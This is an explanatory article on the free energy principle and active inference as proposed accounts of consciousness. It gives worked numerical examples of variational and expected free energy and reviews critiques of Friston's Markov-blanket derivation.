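# Active inference, the free energy principle and consciousness: from staying alive to feeling

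## What the proposal is: from staying alive to having experience

The free energy principle is a mathematical account of how things that last stay the way they are. Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London, developed it from 2005 on. According to the principle, a system that persists as a distinct thing, such as a cell or a brain, behaves as if it were minimising surprise under a model of its world. Surprise here means the negative log probability of an observation under the model, not a feeling. Active inference, a modelling framework that grew out of the principle, treats perception and action as two ways of minimising the same quantity, variational free energy, an upper bound on surprise that a system can actually compute.

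Active inference and the free energy principle began as ideas about brains and behaviour. Since the 2010s, several researchers have tried to use them to explain consciousness. They start from the fact that an animal must keep its temperature, blood oxygen and blood sugar within narrow limits or die. The brain does much of this regulation by predicting the state of the body and acting on those predictions. These researchers argue that experience begins with the animal registering how well or badly the regulation is going.

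### What the proposal has to explain

The proposal tries to explain phenomenal consciousness, usually described in the words of the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who wrote in 1974 that for a conscious organism "there is something it is like to be that organism". The neuroscientist Anil Seth starts from this description in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), and adds that it probably feels like something to be a bat and probably doesn't feel like anything to be a stone. A Venus flytrap and a phone camera both respond to their surroundings, but Cleeremans, Mudrik and Seth, in *Consciousness science* (2025), see little reason to credit either with experience. They also separate what consciousness feels like from what it does, such as making information available for reasoning and speech. A complete account of what it does might still leave open why there is any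 feeling at all, which the philosopher David Chalmers named the hard problem.

Even within this narrower sense, people mean several things by "conscious". The contents of consciousness are what someone experiences at a given moment, such as the red of a chair or the taste of coffee. The global state is a creature's overall condition, such as wakefulness, dreamless sleep, anaesthesia or coma. Much of the literature calls these states "levels", as if they lay on a single scale from coma upwards, though *Grand Challenges in Consciousness Research Across Perception, Cognition, Self, and Emotion* notes that Bayne and colleagues have disputed this. The sense of self is the experience of being someone. It ranges from mood, emotion and the feeling of having a body to reflective thought about oneself as the same person over time. Cleeremans and colleagues expect few people to doubt that dogs have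 the simpler, bodily experiences, but they find no convincing evidence that dogs have reflective self-awareness.

A theory can explain one of these well and another not at all. Cleeremans and colleagues observe that predictive theories of the brain deal mostly with contents. Mark Solms, a neuropsychologist at the University of Cape Town and perhaps the boldest defender of the proposal, starts from wakefulness instead. On the conventional view, the brainstem switches consciousness on and the cortex supplies its qualities. Solms (2019) rejects this division in *The Hard Problem of Consciousness and the Free Energy Principle*. He argues that being awake already feels like something, and that this feeling is affect, the technical word for feelings such as hunger, fear or relief.

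### From Helmholtz to Friston

The oldest strand is unconscious inference, a term the German physicist Hermann von Helmholtz coined in 1867. The light reaching an eye is consistent with many possible scenes. Helmholtz proposed that vision picks a likely one through a process that resembles reasoning, except that the perceiver has no access to it and cannot overrule it. Someone watching a sunset sees the sun go down even if they know that the horizon is moving.

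Helmholtz had little to say about action. In *The predictive brain and its cybernetic origins*, Seth (2015) argues for another ancestor, the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby. Ashby was a leading figure in cybernetics, the mid-twentieth-century study of feedback and control in animals and machines. He began from what he called essential variables, such as blood pressure and blood sugar, which have to stay within limits if the organism is to live. A feedback loop like a thermostat's corrects ordinary deviations. When that loop fails and a variable goes out of bounds, a second loop changes the first loop's settings until the variable is back in range. Ashby built a machine that worked this way, the homeostat, from four linked units, each with a metal needle in a trough of water. When a needle strayed from the centre, the machine changed the electrical resistances between its units, more or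 less at random, until it hit on a stable arrangement.

In 1970 Ashby and Roger Conant published a paper whose title states its claim, that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. How strong the claim is depends on what counts as a model. Seth's example is the Watt governor, a pair of metal balls on a spinning column that rise as a steam engine speeds up and so close its throttle. The position of the balls tracks the engine's speed, so one can call the governor an implicit model of the engine, although it makes no explicit predictions. This loose sense of "model" also underlies the generality problem, the objection that free-energy minimisation describes too many systems to distinguish the conscious ones.

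The third strand is predictive coding. In 1999 Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard published a model of the visual cortex in which higher areas send predictions down and lower areas send back only the errors. The model was not yet connected to free energy. Computer scientists had methods for approximate Bayesian inference, which estimates the likely causes of data when the exact calculation is infeasible. Some of these methods worked by minimising a quantity named free energy after the thermodynamic quantity it resembles in form. According to *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* (2026), this kind of inference was shown in 2003 to yield the error terms of predictive coding.

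Friston combined these ideas in papers published between 2005 and 2010. He reasoned that to stay alive, an organism must on average avoid sensory states that are surprising for its kind, because it would mostly not survive them. A fish out of water, for example, is in a very surprising state. No organism can calculate surprise directly, so it keeps free energy low, either by changing its predictions or by acting to make them come true. Friston applied the idea at almost every scale, from signals between neurons to evolution. *The predictive brain and its cybernetic origins* describes this breadth as among the idea's more controversial features, and Seth considers only cases in which a nervous system plausibly makes explicit predictions.

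### Predictive processing, active inference and the free energy principle

Writers often run these names together, and the differences matter for what would count as evidence.

Predictive processing is a family of theories in which the brain predicts its sensory input and uses the errors to correct its predictions. These theories could turn out to be false, and the evidence is incomplete. Cleeremans and colleagues find substantial support for a link between top-down signals and conscious perception, but call the evidence for explicit sensory prediction errors mixed.

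The free energy principle is a piece of mathematics that covers anything that persists as a distinct thing. According to *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation*, Friston himself has noted that falsifiability is therefore not a clear goal for it.

Active inference sits between them. A modeller writes down a generative model, which is a probability model of how hidden states of body and world produce observations, and derives what an agent with that model would perceive and do. A particular model may or may not fit an animal's behaviour. Some writers, including Cleeremans and colleagues, use "active inference" more narrowly, for only the half of the process in which an agent acts to bring about the input it predicted rather than revising the prediction.

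The relationship between the free energy principle, active inference and predictive processing is not entirely settled. Seth treated predictive processing as a special case of the principle in 2015. *Design, Cups, and Blankets* (2026) describes active inference as a corollary of the principle and states that it is not fully equivalent to predictive processing. Lu's interview with Friston, *Bayesian brain computing and the free-energy principle* (2024), presents the principle as entailing that the brain performs Bayesian inference, but leaves open many schemes by which it might do so. If neuroscientists found that the cortex contains no error-signalling neurons, predictive coding would be in serious trouble, but the principle would be unaffected. Equally, the security of the principle's mathematics does not support a claim about which brain process is conscious.

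### The argument in five premises

None of its defenders puts the case in quite this form, but the argument from staying alive to having experience has five steps.

1. Organisms persist only within viable bounds.
2. Staying within those bounds fits the description of minimising free energy under a model of the organism's own body.
3. This regulation makes some states count as better, and others as worse, for the organism.
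4. The organism feels that valuation, and this feeling is the basic form of consciousness.
5. So the framework can explain which systems are conscious.

The first premise is ordinary biology, and premise 2 restates it in Friston's terms. Self-organising systems last by keeping to a small set of preferred states instead of dispersing over all possible ones. Solms identifies these preferred states with the set points of homeostasis, the process that corrects a bodily variable after it deviates. Whether low surprise coincides with staying alive is a separate question, since an organism's model can assign high probability to states that are bad for the organism.

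Premise 3 brings in value. *Interoceptive inference, emotion, and predictive selfhood*, another part of Seth's 2015 work, shows why the inside of the body is special. An unexpected sight is often harmless and sometimes welcome, because an animal learns by exploring, but an unexpected level of oxygen in the blood is likely to be bad for the animal. So a deviation inside the body matters to the organism in a way that a wrong guess about a distant tree usually doesn't. This is still a fact about what helps or harms an organism, and saying it of a bacterium wouldn't imply that the bacterium feels anything.

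Premise 4 introduces feeling, and with it most of the philosophical difficulty. According to Solms, an organism feels movement away from a set point, and the growing uncertainty that comes with it, as unpleasure, and feels the return as pleasure. In his phrase, consciousness is "felt uncertainty". *Bayesian theories of consciousness*, a 2021 review, reconstructs the link to the earlier steps: because this monitoring serves survival, it is already laden with value and sorts states into good and bad from the organism's own point of view. Solms then asks how a feeling could occur without anyone feeling it. He thinks vision and memory can occur without being experienced, which is why theories built on them run into the hard problem. His critics can reply that calling the regulatory process a feeling does not establish that it is one. The word "feeling" is also used in two senses. Seth explains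 phenomenal consciousness as its "feeling like" something to be a system, and adds that this need not involve emotion, whereas Solms means emotion or something close to it. Premise 4 needs an argument to get from the broad sense to the narrow one.

The last premise is about which systems have experiences, and it can be false even if premise 4 is true of humans. Even if every human experience rests on felt regulation of the body, it does not follow that every regulated body has experiences, and Solms denies that every one does. He does not believe that thermostats are conscious, or even that all living things are, and he points out that people regulate their blood pressure without feeling it. He claims that feeling arises when a complex organism meets a situation its reflexes did not prepare it for, and has to rank its needs and choose. This is a further condition beyond minimising free energy,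 and much of the later debate is about whether conditions of this kind, rather than free energy minimisation itself, explain experience.

### Who defends it, and who only uses the tools

Solms holds premise 4 at full strength, with affect as the elemental form of consciousness and the upper brainstem as its source. He and Friston worked out the formal version in a 2018 paper. Friston has also pursued other routes. Seth cites a separate 2018 work by Friston for the idea that the felt thickness of the present moment may go with inference that stretches over time.

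Seth is more tentative about premise 4 and builds premise 5 differently. He argues that emotional experience gets its good or bad character from predictions that serve to control the body, while visual experience gets its character from predictions about what is out there. He suggests that beneath both there is "perhaps" a minimal state, a shapeless feeling of simply being alive. This feeling is not obviously pleasant or unpleasant. Seth also defends what he calls biological naturalism, the view that only living systems are conscious, though not necessarily all of them. The requirement is being alive, and the free energy principle helps to explain why life might matter. On its own, this necessary condition can exclude candidates but doesn't determine which of the remaining organisms have experiences.

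The philosopher Jakob Hohwy also belongs to this group, but his claim is narrower. Seth cites their joint work of 2020 for the view that what a person consciously perceives is the brain's best guess about the causes of its sensory signals. This view concerns the contents of consciousness, so one can accept it without having an opinion about whether feeling came first. It doesn't supply premise 5 either. Cleeremans and two colleagues, one of them Seth, write that the core commitments of predictive processing do not directly specify a necessary or sufficient basis for consciousness, or a way to tell conscious from unconscious processing. They see its value in finding systematic links between brain processes and features of experience.

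Most people who work with these tools are not trying to explain consciousness. *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* lists applications in psychiatry, robotics, physics and economics, and states that the free energy principle makes no inherent claims about the character of consciousness. *Beyond the Post Hoc User Study* (2026) uses active inference to model how people make decisions from visual displays, and *Design, Cups, and Blankets* applies it to product design. Even researchers who are interested in consciousness may take their theory of it from elsewhere. *Integrated Information in the Active Inference Framework* (2026) studies simple artificial agents that learn by active inference, and compares their free energy with measures from integrated information theory. This separate theory, associated with Giulio Tononi, derives its mathematics from axioms about experience.

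## How free energy models perception and action

Active inference uses two scores, whether it is applied to consciousness or to how someone reads a chart. Variational free energy, F, scores a belief given what the agent has already observed. Expected free energy, G, scores a possible course of action by the observations it would probably bring. Both are ordinary probability calculations and can be illustrated with one animal that has one unreliable sensor.

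### Variational free energy

An animal is resting in its burrow. Its body is either cold or warm enough, but its brain can't check this directly and relies on a signal from temperature sensors. The signal occurs with probability 0.8 if the animal is cold and 0.2 if it isn't. Before any signal arrives, the animal's model gives being cold a probability of 0.1. The prior, p(s), is the probability of each hidden state, and the likelihood, p(o|s), is the probability of the observation in each state. Together they make up the generative model.

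Now the signal occurs. The probability that the animal is cold and the signal occurs is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, and the probability of a false alarm is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, so the signal's overall probability, p(o), is 0.26. The surprise is −ln 0.26, or about 1.35 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms). By Bayes' rule, the probability that the animal is cold given the signal, the posterior p(s|o), is 0.08 / 0.26, or about 0.31. The animal is still probably warm enough, because it is rarely cold and false alarms are common.

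With two hidden states this is easy. In general, p(o) is a sum over every combination of hidden causes, and thirty yes-or-no causes already make more than a billion combinations. Variational inference avoids the sum by starting with some belief, q(s), and improving it. "Belief" here means a probability distribution that physical variables in the brain supposedly encode, and the animal doesn't have to be thinking anything. The obvious way to score q would be its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the posterior, a measure that is zero when two distributions match and positive otherwise. But the posterior is exactly what the animal doesn't have. Free energy replaces it with the joint probability p(o,s), which is just the prior times the likelihood:

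F = E_q[ln q(s) − ln p(o,s)]

E_q is an average over the hidden states, weighted by the belief. By the product rule, p(o,s) equals p(s|o) times p(o), and substituting this splits F in two:

F = KL[q(s) ‖ p(s|o)] − ln p(o)

The first term is the divergence of the belief q from the true posterior, and the second is the surprise. The divergence can't be negative, so F is an upper bound on the surprise and equals it only when q equals the true posterior. The surprise doesn't depend on q, so the belief with the lowest F is the one closest to the posterior. The animal can find this belief by minimizing F, without calculating the posterior.

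The same joint probability also equals p(o|s) times p(s), which gives a version the animal can actually compute:

F = KL[q(s) ‖ p(s)] − E_q[ln p(o|s)]

The first term, complexity, measures how far the belief has moved from the prior. The second expectation, accuracy, measures how well the belief accounts for the signal. For three beliefs the animal might hold after the signal, the rounded figures are:

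| Believed probability of being cold | Complexity | Accuracy | F | Divergence from the posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 (unrevised) | 0 | −1.47 | 1.47 | 0.12 |
| 0.31 (posterior) | 0.16 | −1.18 | 1.35 | 0 |
| 0.90 (overreaction) | 1.76 | −0.36 | 2.12 | 0.77 |

The unrevised belief adds no complexity but explains the signal badly. The overreaction explains it best, but the added complexity outweighs the better fit. *On the Minimal Theory of Consciousness Implicit in Active Inference* (Whyte, Corcoran and colleagues, 2024) explains that the complexity penalty is useful because sensory input is noisy, and an agent that changed its beliefs to fit every signal would soon have to revise them again. Friston, Seth and Hohwy, who disagree about consciousness, are all co-authors of the paper, so they share this account of the mathematics.

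No belief gets F below the surprise, 1.35. Revising the belief closes the gap between the two but doesn't change the surprise. Buckley, Kim and colleagues (2017) stress this point in *The free energy principle for action and perception*, because the principle is supposed to explain how organisms avoid surprising states, and perception alone can't do that.

### Predictive coding

The predictive coding that Rao and Ballard proposed for the visual cortex comes out of F as a special case. Replace the two hidden states with a continuous body temperature. The animal expects 38 °C, and its sensors report 36. Assume that the prior and the sensor noise both have the bell-shaped Gaussian form, and that a single best estimate, s, can stand in for the whole belief. With fixed variances, F then reduces, apart from a constant, to two squared errors:

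F = ½ [(o − g(s))² / Σ_o + (s − s_p)² / Σ_p]

Here g(s) is the reading the sensors ought to give at temperature s, s_p is the temperature expected beforehand, and the two Σs are the variances of the sensor noise and of the prior. To lower F, the estimate moves downhill:

ds/dt = g′(s) (o − g(s)) / Σ_o + (s_p − s) / Σ_p

Suppose for simplicity that a correct sensor reading equals the temperature, and that both variances are 1. The process then runs as follows.

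1. The estimate starts at 38, and the unit that holds it sends down a prediction of 38.
2. An error unit compares the prediction with the reading of 36, divides the difference of −2 by the variance, and sends the result up.
3. The estimate starts to fall. As it leaves 38, a second error appears, between the estimate and the prior expectation, and pulls it back up.
4. At 37 the two errors cancel and the estimate stops. F has fallen from 2 to 1.

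Precision is the inverse of variance, so dividing by the variance is the same as multiplying by precision. If the sensors are more reliable, with a variance of 0.25 and a precision of 4, the estimate settles at 36.4. If they are less reliable, with a variance of 4, it settles at 37.6. The same cold reading therefore changes the estimate more when its precision is higher. Buckley and colleagues note that many writers associate this weighting with attention.

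A brain would need many such layers. In the hierarchical version, the estimate at each level serves as the observation for the level above and supplies the prior for the level below. Buckley and colleagues describe three things that change at different speeds. Neural activity changes fastest and encodes the current estimates. The strengths of connections between neurons change more slowly and encode how causes produce sensations. The gain on the error units, which encodes precision, changes more slowly still. All three change in ways that lower F, the slower two by lowering its total over time.

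Little of this follows from free energy alone. Gershman (2019), in *What does the free energy principle tell us about the brain?*, lists what Friston and his colleagues had to assume to derive it: a hierarchical model, beliefs that treat the hidden causes as independent, Gaussian distributions, a quadratic approximation to F, and a downhill search for the minimum. Changing any of these may produce a different algorithm. Some may also be wrong about brains. Buckley and colleagues point out that engineers often need distributions with several peaks to guide a robot, and that a downhill search can stop in a local minimum. They also mention the rival proposal that brains draw samples from a distribution instead of encoding its mean and variance.

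### Action: changing the input

An estimate of 37 is the best available compromise, but it leaves F at 1, and revising the belief further can't lower it. The animal can lower F by warming up. If its sensors came to read 38, both errors would vanish and F would fall to zero. In the two-state version, an action that stops the signal reduces the surprise from 1.35 nats to −ln 0.74, or 0.30 nats.

The rule for action, a, has the same downhill form as the rule for s, but works through the observation:

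da/dt = −κ (do/da) (∂F/∂o)

The constant κ sets the speed. The factor do/da is how the sensation changes with the action, which the agent must know or approximate. *An active inference implementation of phototaxis* (2017) uses the same pair of rules for an agent that seeks light.

Knowing do/da would be hard if it meant calculating which muscle contractions will produce a given view of a room. Active inference simplifies the problem by using reflexes. The brain predicts the signals from sensors in the muscles and joints, and a reflex arc contracts the muscle until the signals match the prediction. In this account, the brain bends a leg by predicting the sensations of a bent leg. The spinal cord only has to cancel a local error, which it can do because the relation between muscle and sensor is simple. Whyte and colleagues describe homeostatic reflexes in the same way, with the set point encoded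 as a prior expectation.

Buckley and colleagues simulated an agent to show perception and action working together. The agent sits on a line with a heat source, senses its temperature and how fast that is changing, and can move. It starts at a temperature of 20, and its model contains a desired temperature of 4. First they kept it from moving. With much higher precision on the sensory data than on the model's expectations, the agent estimated its temperature correctly. With equal precision on both, its estimate fell between the real and desired temperatures. Then they let the agent move, and it travelled away from the source until its temperature reached 4, matching the desired one.

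The agent moved because its model falsely describes a world in which temperature drifts to 4 by itself, whereas temperature on the line depends only on distance from the source. This produces a persistent error that the agent can remove only by making the false expectation true. The scheme works if the expectation persists despite contrary evidence, so a great deal depends on precision. Buckley and colleagues report that the agent's behaviour was extremely sensitive to the precision settings. Precisions are supposed to regulate themselves by minimising free energy too, but Buckley and colleagues thought it was far from clear how this would work in an animal doing something complicated.

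### Expected free energy

A reflex responds to a signal that is already there. To decide between staying in the burrow and moving to a warmer place, the animal has to compare signals it hasn't yet received. Active inference does this by giving each policy, π, an expected free energy. In the form that Whyte and colleagues use, it is

G(π) = KL[q(o|π) ‖ p(o|C)] + E_q[H(p(o|s))] − novelty

The first term is risk, the divergence between the observations the animal predicts under the policy and the ones it prefers (C in the model). The second is ambiguity. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, so ambiguity is high when the policy leads to states in which the sensors could report almost anything. *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (2020) traces ambiguity to the agent observing only part of its situation. Novelty is how much the agent expects to learn about the model itself,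 such as how reliable its sensors are. It has a minus sign because it counts in a policy's favour.

Suppose the animal prefers a 0.05 probability of receiving a cold signal. After the first signal, it believes with probability 0.31 that it is cold. If it stays put, it predicts another signal with probability 0.31 × 0.8 + 0.69 × 0.2, or about 0.385. The risk is 0.385 × ln(0.385/0.05) + 0.615 × ln(0.615/0.95), or about 0.52. Seeking warmth would reduce the probability of being cold to 0.05 and the predicted probability of a signal to 0.23, and the same formula gives a risk of 0.19. The ambiguity is 0.50 for both policies, because the signal is wrong one time in five whether or not the animal is cold. Novelty is zero, because the animal already knows the probability of a signal when it is cold (0.8) and when it is not (0.2).

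| Policy | Probability of being cold | Predicted signal | Risk | Ambiguity | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay put | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 1.02 |
| Seek warmth | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Stay and get a clear reading | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.06 | 0.40 |
| Stay and numb the sensors | 0.31 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Between the first two policies, the animal chooses to seek warmth because that policy has the lower score. In the model of Whyte and colleagues, the agent instead picks a policy at random, with probability proportional to e to the power of −G. Seeking warmth, with a score of 0.69 against 1.02 for the other policy, then has a probability of about 58%.

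In the third row, the animal stays where it is but somehow gets a signal that is right 99% of the time. It is no warmer, but the lower ambiguity gives this policy a score of 0.40, which beats seeking warmth. That is reasonable for an animal with time to spare, since it can find out first and move if necessary. The fourth row is less reassuring because of what the preferences are about.

An equivalent way to write G shows more clearly that it favors gaining information. *A Concise Mathematical Description of Active Inference in Discrete Time* (2024) proves that risk plus ambiguity equals the expected penalty for unwanted observations minus the expected information gain, which is the average change in belief that the next observation will cause. This is 1.18 minus 0.17 for staying put and 0.73 minus 0.04 for seeking warmth. The animal would learn more by staying, where it is less sure of its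 state, but not enough to make up for the extra cold signals. Many other methods for training artificial agents add an exploration bonus to the reward. Friston and others consider it an advantage that G already includes both.

Novelty would matter if the animal had just moved to an unfamiliar burrow and didn't know how well the signal tracks cold there. In the discrete models, the agent counts how often each state has gone with each observation, and the pairs with low counts offer the most novelty. Ambiguity and novelty both make an agent look curious, so telling them apart takes a suitable task. *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?* (Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues, 2026) uses simulations of small grid worlds to do this. In some worlds a sensing action made the observations clearer, while in others its only benefit was what the agent learned about the model. An earlier planning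 method found the useful sensing actions only in the first kind of world, while the paper's new method found them in both.

G as written is also limited because it scores action sequences fixed in advance, as *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors* (2026) notes. An animal planning in this way could compare "walk for ten minutes" with "stay", but not with "walk until it feels warm, then stop", because the last plan depends on observations still to come. When outcomes are uncertain, a planner has to represent how its later actions would change with what it observes.

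### Preferences as prior probabilities

In the example, 0.05 is the probability that the animal would receive a signal if things were as it prefers, while 0.38 is the probability it forecasts if it stays put. Active inference writes both the preference and the forecast as probabilities of the same observation, and this changes how an agent plans. According to *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* (Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley, 2020), the agent supposes that it has reached its goal and asks which actions most probably got it there, instead of asking what to do to reach it.

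Preferences expressed as probabilities can be converted into rewards. As Nuijten and colleagues explain, a preferred probability is proportional to the exponential of a reward, so a reward is the logarithm of a preferred probability plus a constant. If the preferred probabilities are 0.95 for no signal and 0.05 for a signal, the absence of a signal is worth ln 19, or about 2.94, more units of reward than a signal.

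Gershman, a psychologist at Harvard, finds it odd at first sight to equate utility with probability, since probable things can be bad. Someone born into poverty may correctly expect to go without basic goods. The usual defence is that ancestors who spent much time in bad states left fewer descendants, so evolution gave the survivors a built-in expectation of good states. Gershman argues that, whether or not this is true, a theorist who is free to choose the probabilities to match the utilities has only rewritten Bayesian decision theory, in which an agent maximises expected utility given its beliefs. He adds that any utility can be written as a log probability. Experiments are needed to test whether an animal's actual beliefs match the preferences its behaviour reveals.

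How far active inference blurs the line between believing and wanting depends on the model. When the burrow animal plans, it has two separate distributions, a forecast and a preference, which correspond to ordinary belief and desire. New evidence changes the forecast of 0.38 but leaves the preferred 0.05 alone. The line is faint in Buckley and colleagues' heat-avoiding agent, where a single expectation, that temperature tends towards 4, both drives the agent's movements and feeds into its estimate of how hot it is. When the agent can't move, it perceives itself as cooler than it is, much as a person might through wishful thinking. So the claim that active inference turns desires into beliefs holds more fully for reflex-like control than for planning.

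Which action scores best also depends on whether the preferences are about observations or hidden states. In the fourth row of the table, the animal numbs its sensors so that they fire 5% of the time whatever its temperature. It gets exactly the signals it prefers, and G falls to 0.20, the best score of the four, but the animal stays cold. *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (2020) gives a version of the risk term for each kind of preference. If the animal's preferences instead assign probability 0.05 to being cold, seeking warmth scores 0.50 and numbing 0.54, so seeking warmth is slightly better.

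The equations do not determine which of these versions to use, or the value of 0.05. They rank policies by preferences that evolution or a modeller has already put in. Buckley and colleagues say this implicitly assumes that the built-in expectations are good for the organism's survival. If that assumption fails, an agent can minimise free energy perfectly and still die. Critics suggest the example of an animal content to sit in a dark, unsurprising room.

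### Is expected free energy a kind of free energy?

Variational free energy (F) has a clear justification because it is a computable bound on surprise. Expected free energy (G) looks like F with future observations put in. *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022) compares the two formulas, matching complexity in F to risk in G and accuracy to ambiguity, but calls F and G fundamentally different kinds of quantity. F depends on a distribution over states, while G depends on a path of actions. *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience* (2024) adds that G is not a bound on surprise.

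A common argument for G is that an agent which must keep F low can only act to keep its future F low, and since the future is uncertain, it must minimise the expected value. Millidge and colleagues tested this by working out what they consider the natural extension of F into the future. The resulting quantity, which they call the free energy of the future, discourages exploration because it penalises the same information gain that G rewards. So curiosity doesn't follow simply from minimising free energy over time. They proposed a third quantity, the divergence between the future an agent predicts and the future it desires, which still encourages exploration and has a clearer starting point.

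*Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (Nuijten and van de Laar, 2026) reconnected G and F by proving that an agent minimises G, plus a complexity term, when it minimises F for a generative model with some extra priors. These "epistemic priors" make informative states and actions more probable in advance. Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues then found that this wasn't enough for planning, because ordinary inference about the future is too optimistic. For example, an animal that assumes it will end up warm and then infers how may conclude that the burrow will warm up by luck, which no action of its own can bring about. A further correction penalises plans that depend on such luck. In their three grid worlds, agents with both the correction and the epistemic terms did better than agents missing one or both.

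So planning by G can be a case of minimising F, if the modeller adds the right priors and correction. Nuijten and colleagues write that only the choice of correction terms is specific to active inference. *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (2025) argues instead that G gets its form from a version of the free energy principle that covers whole paths through time. The disagreement affects how far the later argument about consciousness can rely on the principle. If Nuijten and colleagues are right, a system could fully satisfy the principle and still have no tendency to gather information.

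### What experiments could falsify

No observation can refute the principle, because it is mathematics. A theory, in Gershman's sense, connects the mathematics to measurable quantities, so observations can refute it. Buckley and colleagues note that a physiologist can't measure F itself, because its value depends on interpreting some brain variables as encoding probabilities. Someone can reject that interpretation, or deny that a particular animal meets the conditions of the mathematics, without finding an error in the proof.

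Researchers test the modelling framework through particular models. The burrow animal model predicts that the animal will seek warmth about 58% of the time. If real animals did so 95% of the time, that model would be wrong, but the modeller could keep the framework by lowering the preferred signal probability from 0.05 to about two in a billion, which yields 95%, or by adding a parameter that makes choices less random. The test becomes serious only when something else sets these numbers, for example if the same preferences must also predict how the animal behaves when food is at stake.

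Even a good fit may not favour active inference over its rivals. Whyte and colleagues acknowledge that the framework's novelty lies in its generality, not in unique predictions, and that many narrower models are consistent with it or equivalent to it. Gershman shows that if an agent can hold any belief, minimising F is exact Bayesian inference and predicts nothing new about perception. Differences appear when the agent's beliefs have to take a simplified form. An agent that treats connected hidden causes as independent makes systematic errors, such as weighting the same evidence differently depending on its order, and researchers have found errors of this sort in people. When outcomes are uncertain, an agent that minimises G should also avoid variable outcomes more than one that seeks only information. Curiosity alone doesn't distinguish active inference from its rivals, because ordinary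 decision theory also recommends gathering information when it will be useful later.

The claims about neurons are the easiest to test. In the predictive coding version, as Whyte and colleagues summarise it, neurons in the deep layers of the cortex hold the estimates and send predictions down to lower areas, while neurons in the superficial layers compute errors and send them up. In the discrete models that handle planning, the average voltage of a population of neurons represents the logarithm of a probability, its firing rate represents the probability itself, and the brain responses that electrodes pick up reflect how fast the firing rate is changing. Recordings could contradict either account without contradicting the other, and Whyte and colleagues say that how the predictive coding equations map onto cortical circuits is still being researched. When recordings contradict an account,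 Gershman advises asking which assumption failed: that the brain is Bayesian at all, that it uses this approximation, or that it has this particular model of the world.

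## Does low surprise mean staying alive?

If the burrow animal's model had given being cold a high probability, the animal would have lowered its free energy by freezing. Defenders of the free energy principle think real organisms avoid this because anything that keeps itself in its characteristic states already behaves as if it had a suitable model of its world. The first two premises of the argument about consciousness depend on this claim. If low surprise doesn't reliably keep an animal alive, the animal could register its own surprise without registering how well it is doing.

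### Markov blankets

To say that a system persists, one has to say what counts as the system. Friston does this with a Markov blanket, an idea from statistics. Take every variable that describes the system and its surroundings, and sort them into four groups. Internal states are inside the system and external states are outside it. Sensory states carry influence from the outside in, and active states carry it from the inside out. The sensory and active states together are a Markov blanket if, for someone who already knows their values, learning the internal states would reveal nothing more about the external ones. With i for internal, e for external and b for blanket states, the condition is

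p(i, e | b) = p(i | b) p(e | b)

The inside and outside of a cell can still be closely related, as long as the whole relation runs through the blanket. Kirchhoff, Parr and colleagues (2018), in *The Markov blankets of life*, use the cell as an intuitive example, since a cell whose boundary decays stops being a distinct thing. For a nervous system, the sensory states are those of the sense organs, and the active states are those of the muscles and other effectors. Kirchhoff and colleagues also give the example of a gas in a container, where the walls are the blanket and the surrounding heat bath is the outside. So a system doesn't have to be alive to have a Markov blanket.

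### From persisting to looking like inference

Friston published the best-known derivation in 2013. Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020) reconstruct it step by step in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*. A slightly simplified version follows.

1. The states of the system and its surroundings, x, change by fixed rules plus noise: dx/dt = f(x) + ω. The noise is Gaussian and has no memory.
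2. In the long run, the whole spends a fixed share of its time in each region of its possible states. Physicists call such a system ergodic. These shares give a probability for each state, p\*(x), and the surprise of a state is −ln p\*(x).
3. The rules can then be rewritten as f(x) = (Γ + R)∇ln p\*(x). The Γ part, which reflects the size of the noise, pushes towards more probable states. The R part circulates among equally probable ones. Friston takes both Γ and R to be constant.
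4. The states divide into the four groups. Internal and active states don't respond directly to external ones, and external and sensory states don't respond directly to internal ones.
5. Internal and active states each move towards higher probability along their own directions. This assumes that the circulating flow doesn't link them to the other groups.
6. Each internal state stands for a belief about the outside, q(e|i). Free energy is then F = −ln p\*(b, i) + KL[q(e|i) ‖ p\*(e|b, i)], and the internal and active states move so as to reduce it.
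7. Steps 5 and 6 describe the same movement, one without the divergence term and one with it. The divergence therefore makes no difference, and Friston concludes that the belief matches the true posterior. The internal states appear to have solved a problem of Bayesian inference.

A marble in a bowl that someone keeps shaking illustrates the third step. The marble spends most of its time near the bottom, so the bottom is its most probable position, and it rolls that way between shakes. One can describe this as reducing surprise, because "unsurprising" in the derivation just means "usual for this system". The marble's probabilities come from where it spends its time, whereas the burrow animal's preferences could differ from the states it has usually been in.

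### Gaps in the derivation

Biehl and colleagues tested the steps on linear systems with Gaussian noise, where one can calculate p\* exactly. They found that the literature contained two definitions of a Markov blanket, neither of which implies the other. One specifies which variables directly influence which, as in step 4. The other is the statistical condition above.

A small calculation shows that a system can have a blanket in its wiring without having one in its statistics. Suppose the burrow animal's skin temperature fluctuates and affects both its core and the air around it, with no other influences among the three. The skin is then a blanket between core and air in the wiring. But the core and the air respond slowly, so both still depend on earlier skin temperatures, which the present one doesn't reveal. If all three have equal noise and return to their averages at the same rate,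 and the strength of the skin's influence equals that rate, the correlation between core and air is 0.33. For a given skin temperature it falls to 0.20, whereas a statistical blanket would require it to be zero.

Step 5 also fails in general, even when a system has both kinds of blanket, because the circulating flow can link groups that the derivation treats as separate. Some later papers assume that these links are absent. Biehl and colleagues show that one such assumption, combined with the wiring condition, arranges the four groups in a chain: external, sensory, active, internal. The sensory states then don't directly influence the internal states, and the active states don't directly influence the external ones, so the names "sensory" and "active" no longer seem to fit.

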